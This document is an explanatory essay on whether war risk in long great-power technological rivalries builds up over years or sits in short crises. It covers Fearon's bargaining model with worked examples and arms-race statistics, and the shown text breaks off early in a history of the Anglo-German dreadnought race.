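# Long Rivalry, Crisis and War during Rapid Technological Change

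## Rivalry, crisis and war: the question and the basic theory

Great powers have repeatedly competed for years over fast-changing technologies, such as battleships before 1914 and nuclear weapons after 1945. The competitors did not fight each other in most of those years, but some of the contests ended in war, and in others leaders seriously discussed attacking to gain or keep a technical advantage, or to stop a rival from gaining one. Scholars of international relations ask whether the danger in such a contest lies in the slow shift of power over years or in the few short confrontations that interrupt it. Artificial intelligence has revived this question. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree over whether a long, ambiguous run-up to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across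 a broad range of tasks) would be more dangerous than a fast race towards it.

### How rivalry, crisis and war nest

A rivalry, or sustained strategic competition, is a many-year contest between two states, each of which treats the other as its main competitor and possible enemy. Rivals build weapons, seek allies, spy on each other and restrict what the other can buy, but they spend little of the rivalry fighting.

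An international crisis is a short confrontation in which leaders see a grave threat, little time to act and a raised chance of fighting. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), an academic dataset, uses nearly the same definition. It counts a state as being in a foreign policy crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, know that their time to respond is finite, and think it highly probable that they will become involved in military hostilities. Because these criteria depend on what leaders perceive, one government can be in a crisis while its opponent believes that nothing unusual is happening.

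War is sustained fighting between the armed forces of states. By this definition, an isolated air raid on a reactor is not a war, although the raided state may start one in response.

A rivalry produces crises, and a crisis may lead to war. The Cold War lasted more than forty years, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 took up about two weeks of it. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer* lets users filter its list of crises by protracted conflict. But states without a long rivalry also have crises, and a surprise attack may start a war without a crisis beforehand.

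There are two competing claims about when the risk of war arises in a rivalry. The first is that it builds up over many years. Arms accumulate, planners on each side come to regard war as likely, and a state that is falling behind sees its prospects in a war worsen each year. On this view, the crisis just before the war only triggers it, and if that crisis had passed, another would have led to war. The second claim is that nearly all the risk is concentrated in a few short crises, because leaders are rushed, forces are on alert and a mistake can start the shooting. Once a crisis ends, the risk falls back to a low level, and the rivalry can continue for decades.

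If danger builds up over a rivalry, later crises should be worse than early ones, and the records of governments that chose war should show leaders arguing from long-run trends. If the danger lies in the crises themselves, leaders on the eve of war should be reacting mainly to the events of the past few days. Rivalries that ended peacefully are also evidence, because a trend found in both peaceful and violent cases cannot by itself explain the violence. Both claims can be partly true, since a slow trend may for years have no effect except to raise the risk that a leader will accept when a crisis comes.

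### Preventive attack, preemptive attack and the aims of force

A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, and a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. A preventive attacker looks years ahead and can choose when to strike, whereas a preemptive attacker thinks it has only days or hours. The preventive motive therefore tends to arise in a long rivalry and the preemptive motive in a crisis, although a government with a preventive motive may wait for a crisis to use as a pretext.

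Levy's *Preventive War* adds that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventive attackers want war soon, to avoid a worse war or a worse bargain later. Some preventive attackers try to provoke the rival into moving first so that it takes the blame. Even if the rival is not about to overtake them, a limited gain can be enough if it carries the rival across a military threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Levy prefers to treat prevention as a strategy rather than a type of war, because most wars have several causes and he could think of no war that the preventive motive was sufficient to cause.

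In a technological contest, a state may use force to deny its rival the technology, to preserve its own lead, or to take a scarce input. To deny the technology, it attacks the laboratories, reactors or factories the rival needs to acquire it. Levy's examples include Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian facility in 2007. A denial strike can be small, but Levy observed that its benefit may be too temporary to be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

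A state that is ahead may fight to keep a first-mover advantage, meaning a gain that goes to whoever develops or adopts a technology first. The United States had that option while it alone had nuclear weapons. Preserving a lead can take far more force than a denial strike, because the rival has to stay behind for as long as the lead matters. That could mean attacking repeatedly or occupying the rival's territory.

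A state that wants an input such as oil or ore may attack a third country that has it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that countries that are not self-sufficient must try to secure their wartime supplies, often by controlling land beyond their borders. He said this partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. An international authority that could guarantee access would remove the motive, but no such authority exists.

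### The security dilemma

Even states that only want to be safe can come to threaten one another, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis illustrated it by noting that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, while a state that builds a navy to keep its shipping lanes open also acquires the means to raid coasts, cut trade and isolate colonies. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained before the First World War that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged him half right, because the British navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel between the two countries.

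The dilemma is more severe for vulnerable states. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what the other side does, while a vulnerable one has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable their country was when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand even a Soviet lead, while advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

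Jervis argued that the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds. In the most dangerous, attack has the advantage and states cannot tell whether a rival's weapons are meant for attack or defence. Technology influences both variables, so two rivals can move from a safer world to a more dangerous one even if neither changes its aims.

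### War as a failure of bargaining

The security dilemma explains why states arm against each other, but not why they fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that both sides lose lives and resources in a war. Both would therefore be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever outcome the war would produce. An explanation of war between rational states has to show what prevents such an agreement, and Fearon found that explanations based on anarchy, a shift in power or the expected gains of victory usually did not.

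His model has two states, A and B, that dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A and B c_A and c_B respectively. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is better than war for both. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. Suppose two players dispute $100, each can pay $20 to fight for it, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that leaves each more than $30.

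The result assumes that there is a true probability that one side would win, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the disputed thing is divisible. Fearon doubted that indivisibility often causes wars, because states can usually pay each other or add other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and showed that even when the prize is indivisible, there is a bargain that both sides prefer to war. They could draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war, without the losses that fighting causes. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

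Two things can prevent the deal. One is private information together with a reason to lie about it. If each player in the $100 dispute is sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that rational leaders with the same evidence should not differ like this, so at least one must know something the other does not. States can rarely just tell each other what they know, because every state gains from seeming stronger or more determined than it is. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders underrated Japan's army and navy. They would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement correcting them, and Japan could not explain how it meant to win without making victory less likely.

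Rivals who have studied each other for decades should have fewer such surprises left, so wars of this kind should become rarer as a rivalry ages. Rapid technological change works against this learning because each new weapon brings new secrets.

The other obstacle is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so the other side may not trust a deal that both would prefer to war. More information does not solve this problem. Powell pointed to Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy, and war came as their uncertainty fell.

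Fearon illustrated the preemptive form of the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Formally, A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and with the lower probability p_s if B does. The bargains that neither side wants to break lie between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B, where c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting. If each side's cost is 0.1 and the odds are even when both attack at once, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 when there is no advantage to striking first. It shrinks to 0.45–0.55 if striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, and to a single point if it raises that chance to 60 per cent.

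Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often starts a war by itself. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but their countries had the same armies and railways before July and had stayed at peace. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the room for compromise, which makes other problems in a crisis more likely to lead to war.

He considered preventive motives more common and more important. He argued that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. This can happen even when both sides agree completely about the present and future balance of power and understand each other's motives. The declining state, too, has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept harsher terms, the rival would gain no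 bargaining advantage from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight this year.

The commitment problem takes a third form when the disputed thing is a source of power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because its leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there. In later work, Fearon found that states can settle such disputes through a series of small transfers, as long as each one shifts the military balance only a little. War becomes possible when a single transfer makes the balance jump. Powell examined Fearon's work and showed that this jump must be fairly large if the costs of war are substantial. Transferring a mountain pass may cause such a jump, as may transferring a scarce input on which a whole class of weapons depends.

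### A worked example

A numerical example based on Fearon's model of preventive war shows how the size of a power shift, its speed and the cost of fighting combine. Two states contest a prize that yields 1 a year, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. The declining side would win with probability p this year and with probability p − Δ from next year. A war costs the declining side c, where c = 1 equals one year of the whole prize. The declining side values a gain next year at δ times the same gain today. The rising side makes the offers and gives only what it must to avoid being attacked.

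For the declining side, fighting now is worth

p/(1 − δ) − c.

If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year the rising side will offer just enough to make war unattractive, so peace will be worth what a war would be worth at that time, or zero if the war would be worth less than nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ·max(0, (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c).

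With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.6, owning the prize forever is worth 10, and fighting now is worth 6 − c. If c = 1, fighting is worth 5 and peace at most 5.5 − 9Δ, so the declining side does better by attacking if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 5.6 percentage points. If c = 3, the fall must exceed 7.8 points. If c is 5 or more, attacking is never better, however large the fall, because fighting is worth no more than the one year's prize that the rising side can hand over at once.

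The war at c = 1 is wasteful for both sides. If it also costs the rising side 1, the two together get 8 out of a possible 10. Each would do better under a permanent agreement that gave the declining side, say, 60 per cent of the prize every year. But suppose the declining side's chance of winning is about to drop from 60 to 40 per cent. Both sides know that from next year the rising side can keep the peace by giving it only 30 per cent. To prevent an attack now, the rising side would have to make up the difference in advance by giving the declining side 2.3 this year, but the whole prize yields only 1 a year.

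The same 20-point fall does not cause war if it takes five years, at 4 points a year. The table shows the share of each year's prize that the rising side must hand over when c = 1.

| Year | Declining side's chance of winning | Value of fighting that year | Share that prevents attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5.0 | 86% |
| 2 | 56% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 3 | 52% | 4.2 | 78% |
| 4 | 48% | 3.8 | 74% |
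| 5 | 44% | 3.4 | 70% |
| 6 and after | 40% | 3.0 | 30% |

The necessary payment is less than the prize in every year, so the rising side can make it. The declining side ends up just as weak as it does after the sudden fall, but it never does better by fighting.

Powell stated the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the surplus that peace saves. He found the same mechanism behind preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over sources of power. For instance, a state that declines to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is also a sudden shift in power. Levy gave a more practical reason why speed matters. A rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to find allies, rebuild its own strength or reach an accommodation.

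The direction in which the thresholds move is more reliable than their exact values. If the declining state starts with an 80 per cent chance of winning, it has more to lose, and at c = 1 a fall of only 3.3 points is enough to cause war, so the slide of 4 points a year would bring war at once. If the declining state makes the offers and the rival also loses 1 by fighting, the threshold rises from 5.6 points to about 25.6, and the sudden fall of 20 points no longer causes war. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. That result supports the claim that danger builds up over a rivalry, while the simple example is a reason to look for sudden jumps.

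If war would be ruinous today, peace holds through almost any change in the odds. This is the usual argument for a secure second strike, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one however well the attack went. But if the rival does not yet have that protection, the prospect of its getting it can encourage an attack. Suppose that the declining side's chance of winning stays at 60 per cent, but that the rival is about to acquire a weapon that will raise the cost of war from 1 to 5. For the declining side, fighting now is worth 5 and peace is worth at most 1.9, so it is tempted to attack, most strongly just before the rival acquires the weapon.

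### Danger without a sudden shift

A long rivalry can be dangerous even if the balance never moves, because deterrence costs money every year. Powell showed that a very patient state may prefer war when fighting would destroy fewer resources than arming indefinitely to hold the balance would consume. He illustrated this with a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorial government. Unlike the preventive mechanism, this one depends on how long the contest lasts.

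An arms race is an unusually fast build-up by two states in response to each other, and it need not keep growing more dangerous. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that can each add a unit of weapons in every period and can attack at any time. In the simplest version, an attacker needs a fixed multiple of the defender's weapons to win. Equal rivals stop building once neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. Each builds once if the attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, and three times if it needs one and a half to one. As the defender's advantage disappears, the race goes on for ever. In a richer version of the model, equal rivals may also fight at the start to avoid paying for the race.

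Arms races are harder to predict when one state can build faster than the other. Both may arm for some time before any risk of war appears. In a draft paper, Fearon saw perhaps some tendency for such races to become more dangerous as they proceed, which is tentative support for the idea that danger accumulates.

### What the model leaves out

In the worked example both sides know how far and how fast power will shift, but real leaders have to guess. They may not know whether a rival's programme will succeed, how much it would matter in war, or whether their own country could catch up. Levy suggested that leaders use the speed of a rival's rise as a rough sign of how far it will go, so an early spurt may alarm them more than it should.

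A rising state can try to reassure its rivals. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why such a state does not simply reduce its expected future power, and noted that states often do something similar when they accept demilitarised zones or abandon armament programmes. Secrecy, by contrast, can lead to war. Debs and Monteiro, as summarised in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance), argued that if everyone could see a military programme from the start, the threat of attack would deter the rising state from beginning it. Preventive war over such programmes therefore requires uncertainty. States that want to change the balance hide their efforts or keep them ambiguous, and a nervous rival may then attack a country that has no weapons programme.

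The example also treats each state as a single person. Powell constructed a case in which a country would gain from a settlement but its government fights anyway, because victory would improve the ruling faction's chance of staying in power. Domestic politics can also restrain leaders. A leader who starts a war now suffers the political damage from it, while the harm from waiting may fall on a successor. Levy thought it plausible that this incentive to wait, together with public opposition, makes democracies more reluctant to fight preventive wars, but he rejected the claim that they never fight them.

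Leaders also make errors of judgment. Levy cited psychological evidence that people take larger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would make a declining state more willing to fight a preventive war than it would be if it weighed the odds soberly. Fearon's theory assumes rational states, but he did not think that states always behave rationally. A rational government that meets unexpected firmness in a crisis should sometimes conclude that its opponent is stronger, and its own chance of victory lower, than it had believed. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way, although they often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

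Even a correct theory of this kind would not predict which crisis will end in war. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why war broke out in a particular case is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, the theory can at best identify situations in which war is more likely, and researchers have to test it across many cases. Such tests have a measurement problem because, as Bell and Johnson explained in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), the theory concerns how leaders expected the balance of power to change, while the usual data record only what the balance was.

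## What the statistics show about rivalries, arms races and crises

To test these theories statistically, researchers need a list of confrontations that includes those that ended peacefully. Most use a list of militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The list goes back to 1816. Only a small fraction of its disputes became wars, usually defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Researchers compare how often war followed under different conditions, such as between old enemies or after an arms race.

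### Wars between long-standing rivals

Wars are heavily concentrated among pairs of states that have clashed before. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz (2000) classed two states as enduring rivals if they had at least six disputes over at least twenty years. Few of the pairs that had a dispute meet this standard, yet enduring rivals fought about half of all wars since 1816. Pairs with only one or two disputes were the least likely to have fought at least one war, and enduring rivals were the most likely.

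These figures do not show that rivalry causes war. Some of the pattern follows from the definition, since a pair must have many disputes to qualify as an enduring rivalry, and each dispute is another opportunity for war. Selection also contributes, because hostile pairs are the ones that become rivals. France and Germany both wanted Alsace-Lorraine, and India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. A disputed territory gives two states a reason both to clash repeatedly and to fight a war, so the wars might have happened even if the earlier disputes had no effect.

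Researchers also identify rivals by whether the two governments saw each other as rivals, and call such pairs strategic rivals. Colaresi and Thompson (2002), in *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, compared this concept with the protracted conflicts in the International Crisis Behavior data. The concepts are not identical, but both emphasise the history between the states. Defining rivals by perception avoids counting disputes twice, once to identify the rivalry and again to measure its danger. But this method relies on historians' judgments, and historians have probably written more about the rivals that fought.

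### Whether later crises are more dangerous

If danger builds up over a rivalry, the fifth crisis between two states should be more likely to end in war than the first. In *"Hot Hand"*, Gartzke and Simon (1999) doubted that the rivalry data showed any such connection between successive disputes. The title refers to basketball spectators' belief that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again, although random shooting also produces streaks.

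Luck could make some pairs of states look like rivals. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each have a dispute once every ten years on average, at random times. After twenty years the average pair has had two disputes, but about 17 pairs have had six or more. A researcher who identified rivals by counting disputes would classify those 17 as enduring rivals. They would account for only about 5 per cent of all disputes, so luck alone would not produce the heavy clustering in the historical record, but luck together with lasting differences between pairs could. For example, neighbours with a border quarrel would clash often for as long as the quarrel lasted, even if no clash made the next one more likely.

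In *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?*, another 2002 article, Colaresi and Thompson used the International Crisis Behavior data and found that the risk of escalation grew with repeated crises between the same states. This finding is the most direct statistical support for the claim that danger accumulates, and it fits the idea that leaders who backed down once feel less able to do so again.

Selection could still produce part of this result. Suppose that half of all pairs have a fixed 2 per cent risk of war in any crisis, and that the other half, which are more hostile, have a fixed 18 per cent risk. The average risk in a first crisis is 10 per cent. If only the more hostile pairs go on to have a sixth crisis, the risk in sixth crises is 18 per cent. The average risk has almost doubled, although the risk for each pair has stayed the same. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing for shared borders,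 alliances and relative strength, but they cannot allow for hostility that no one has measured.

### The cumulative risk of repeated crises

Even if crises do not grow more dangerous, a long rivalry can be much more dangerous than a single crisis. If each crisis has the same probability p of ending in war, and the outcome of one does not affect the next, the chance of at least one war in n crises is

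1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of six crises carries a 10 per cent risk of war, the chance that at least one leads to war is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. All the danger in this example comes from the crises, as one of the two competing claims holds, but the risk accumulates when a rivalry keeps producing them.

The table compares that steady risk with one that rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Each cumulative figure is the chance of at least one war by the end of that crisis.

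| Crisis | Steady risk | Cumulative | Rising risk | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 11% | 28% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 13% | 38% |
| 6 | 10% | 47% | 15% | 47% |

The two rivalries have the same overall chance of war, so the finding that long rivalries contain more wars cannot show whether danger accumulates from one crisis to the next. Researchers have to compare early crises with late ones to find out, as Colaresi and Thompson did.

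Whether the risk is steady or rising matters most to governments late in a rivalry. Two states that have come through five crises face a 10 per cent risk in the sixth if the risk is steady and a 15 per cent risk if it has been rising. If the risk is steady, handling crises more safely helps about as much as having fewer of them. Halving the risk in each of six crises cuts the total risk from 47 to 26 per cent, and halving the number of crises cuts it to 27 per cent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a frightening crisis persuades leaders to be more careful, which could make later crises safer.

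In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke expected that scholars might become quite good at anticipating crises but would probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones would become wars. If he was right, an observer at the start of a crisis has little reason to think its risk of war differs from the average for crises, and much of what can be forecast about a rivalry is how many crises it will produce.

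### The dispute over arms races

The mathematical study of arms races began with Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and pacifist. In his model, x and y are the armaments of two states, which change over time according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

In this model, each of two states arms in response to the other's weapons, at rates k and l. The burden of its own weapons slows each state down, at rates a and b, and g and h stand for the two states' grievances. Arms settle at a stable level if kl is smaller than ab and grow without limit if kl is larger. The model cannot show whether a runaway race ends in war, because its states react automatically and never decide whether to attack.

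*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 disputes. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent). If these figures were right, an arms race would be almost enough on its own to predict that a dispute would lead to war.

Other researchers soon challenged the result. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's list of arms races, because Wallace had not published the measure behind it. The method Wallace described would also have counted cases in which only one side was arming. Wallace also divided the two world wars into separate wars between pairs of states. If five countries fight three others, this can turn one war into as many as 15 cases, all with the same origins. Wallace included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had been under way for years.

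When Diehl counted the cases again in 1983, 3 of 13 arms races ended in war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the 73 disputes without an arms race (12 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but 13 races are too few to rule out a real effect. If two more of them had ended in war, the difference would have been significant by the usual standard.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reran the comparison with several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. Using Diehl's measure and all disputes between major states, she found that war followed 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race and 17 of 204 without one. If arms races made no difference, about six wars would have followed the 53 disputes, and a gap this wide would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

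Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals show a similar result. The measure of mutual military build-ups is provisional, and fighting between the two states counts as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people.

| Count | War after an arms race or mutual build-up | War without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
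| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the counts other than Wallace's, disputes that followed an arms race were two to three times as likely to end in war as other disputes, but about three-quarters of them still ended without war. Many wars also began without an arms race, including 17 of the 31 in Sample's count. None of the four counts shows a lower rate of war after an arms race, so they don't support the maxim that a state should prepare for war if it wants peace.

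Build-ups may be associated with war because states arm when they already expect to fight. *Just Part of the Game?* (Rider, Findley and Diehl, 2011) therefore examined arms races inside and outside rivalries. It found that the link between arms races and war depended on rivalry, with the added risk appearing among states that were already rivals. The newer data are consistent with this finding. They include only confrontations between rivals, and war was still more common after a mutual build-up. An arms race is therefore less likely to be just another sign that two states are enemies. But these results do not show how much of the added risk comes from the weapons and how much from an especially hostile period in the rivalry.

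Researchers also disagree about what an arms race is. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, noted that scholars have written books on arms races without defining the term. Colin Gray, a strategist who proposed a widely used definition in 1971, concluded 25 years later that no one could usefully define an arms race or show that it worked differently from other kinds of strategic rivalry. All armed forces replace old equipment, so statistical studies set a threshold for unusually fast growth, but Wallace and his critics disagreed partly over which build-ups should count. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether competition in AI is an arms race.

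### Military spending and the risk of conflict

Military budgets are easier to measure than arms races. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers spending and conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. It counts any conflict, civil or between states, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It compares each country's years of higher and lower spending, allowing for worldwide trends and for whether the country was already fighting.

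They found no increase in conflict in the first few years after a rise in spending, and conflict was slightly less likely ten years later. A 12 per cent rise, the average size of a yearly change, went with a fall of about 2 per cent in the likelihood of conflict. For a country with an average risk, that is a fall from a 26 per cent chance of conflict in a given year to about 25.5 per cent. If spending rose by 12 per cent every year for ten years, the likelihood fell by about 8 per cent.

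Governments often spend more because they expect trouble, which should make spending look more likely to cause conflict than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore argued that spending is unlikely to increase conflict and may reduce it by more than they measured. The same 12 per cent rise went with a 3.6 per cent fall in conflict for democracies but a rise of just under 1 per cent for autocracies. They took this as a sign that some autocracies arm in order to attack.

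This finding has limited relevance to rivalry between great powers because the fall in conflict came entirely from fighting between governments and non-state groups such as rebels. Spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states. The short-run effect also depends on the period studied. When Benmelech and Monteiro estimated it using only the years up to a chosen date, higher spending was associated with more conflict until they included the late 1990s. The results are therefore least reassuring for the Cold War, the closest parallel in their data to a long technological rivalry.

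Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of states that had been in conflict at least once since 1948, adding the two countries' budgets together. Joint spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between the two, though the data contained only 40 such conflicts. When they included indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in joint spending was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. They interpreted this as deterrence between states, but a state may stop supporting its rival's enemies without becoming any less likely to fight the rival itself.

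Joint spending is a poor measure of the power shifts that matter in Fearon's model, because the total can rise when both states build at the same pace, which leaves the balance unchanged, or when one is rapidly overtaking the other.

The study does bear on another part of the bargaining theory, which implies that a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement. When the combined spending of all the participants in a conflict rose by 12 per cent, yearly battle deaths rose by 1.8 per cent. Benmelech and Monteiro concluded that making war more destructive does relatively little to prevent it. One explanation they offered is that conflicts persist once they have started. The best predictor of whether a country would be fighting in a given year was whether it had been fighting the year before.

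### Preemptive wars and expected shifts in power

Preemptive wars have been rare, although preemption is the most familiar explanation of how a crisis could lead to a war that neither side wanted. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter (1995) examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classified only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

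The count supports Fearon's doubt that a first-strike advantage often starts a war by itself. It does not show that crises are safe, because a war can begin in a crisis for other reasons, such as when a leader overestimates the other side's willingness to back down. It also does not measure how dangerous it is for both sides to fear a surprise attack, which would require a list of the times they had this fear but did not fight. With only three wars, one disputed classification matters, especially that of 1914, which is an influential case in almost every debate about arms races and crises.

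Preventive motives are harder to count, because a government may have one without attacking and may attack for several reasons at once. Bell and Johnson therefore estimated how much the balance of power between two states was likely to shift, and found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger, as the commitment problem implies.

This result favours the view that long-run trends matter. But a measure built from national statistics is a rough substitute for what leaders believed, and it is likely to miss the sudden shifts that are most dangerous according to the theory. A secret weapons programme, or a laboratory close to a breakthrough, may not appear in figures for industry, population or military spending until after the shift.

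### Moves within a crisis

Studies that record only whether a crisis ended in war leave out what leaders did during it. Political scientists have recently combined human and machine coding to analyse the actions taken in 475 crises over the last century. They estimated whether each kind of action tended to lengthen or shorten a crisis, and treated those that lengthened it as escalatory. This puts actions as different as threats, mobilisations and offers to negotiate on a common scale.

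Such a scale could help to test whether rivals use harsher methods in later crises, which a count of wars would not show. But a longer crisis is not always more dangerous. A crisis can last a long time because both sides are acting cautiously, and a short one may leave leaders too little time to correct a mistake. Leaders also choose their moves to suit the situation, so if they mobilise mainly in crises that were already severe, mobilisation will seem to prolong crises even when it has no effect.

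### Great powers and nuclear-armed rivals

Most of the cases in these studies differ greatly from a contest between two great powers over a new technology. Many of the disputes are between neighbours over a border. Great powers have fought few wars against each other, and the two world wars supply a large share of those cases. Dividing the world wars into pairs of states adds rows of data but no independent evidence.

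The usual measures of an arms race are also outdated. They track military budgets, soldiers and ships, which suited the naval races before 1914. But a state could gain a large advantage through better software or a scientific discovery without an unusual rise in military spending, and a study based on budgets would not count that contest as an arms race.

Pairs of nuclear-armed rivals are even rarer. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war, but the Soviet Union and China fought along their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Neither conflict became a nuclear war. With so few pairs, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each crisis had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten crises without one. That chance would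 drop below 5 per cent only after 29 crises.

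## The dreadnought race and the outbreak of war in 1914

In the years before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, while Germany and Austria-Hungary competed with Russia and France in military strength on land. The naval race drew more public attention and involved faster technical change, but it had eased by about 1912. The land contest was still speeding up in July 1914, and German leaders referred to it far more often when they discussed going to war.

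### Tirpitz's fleet and the "danger zone"

In the 1890s Germany had one of the strongest armies in the world but only a modest navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, persuaded parliament to pass navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that committed the country to a large battle fleet. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. He thought this ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power.

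Officials in Tirpitz's office explained this reasoning in a draft memo of February 1900, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”*. They admitted that Germany had too few ships and bases overseas to seriously damage British trade. But Britain had no army that could protect it if it lost its home fleet, so a German fleet strong enough to threaten that fleet would deter a British attack. The officials did not expect Britain to build enough new ships to remove this threat, because just replacing its old ships by 1920 would require nearly three times the tonnage of the fleet in Germany's first navy law, and it already had trouble recruiting sailors.

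The plan's obvious weakness was that a half-built fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it, so the British would have a reason to destroy it early. Tirpitz called the years of construction the "danger zone", describing the motive for preventive attack from the rising state's point of view. In June 1909 he told the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that the danger would pass in five or six years, once Germany had widened the Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea and fortified the island of Heligoland. Bülow asked how Germany was supposed to get through the danger zone in the meantime.

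### How HMS Dreadnought reset the race

Britain laid down HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns of a single size, while earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any earlier battleship. Sandhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* observed that the new design made all earlier ones obsolete and so wiped out Britain's lead. Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start.

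But the new ships also caused problems for Germany, because they were too big for the Kiel Canal and many German harbours. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wrote to King Edward VII in 1907 that the necessary digging and dredging would cost Germany £12.5 million, and that German yards had not begun a single battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months. The letter appears in his autobiography, *Memories* (Fisher, 1919).

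The dreadnoughts on each side can be counted from a list of ships that the British government gave Parliament in March 1912, printed in Hansard (1912), the official parliamentary record. The table includes battle cruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour. It counts German ships from the start of their official trials, so it may show them as ready a few months too early.

| End of year | Britain | Germany | German ships as a share of British |
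|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
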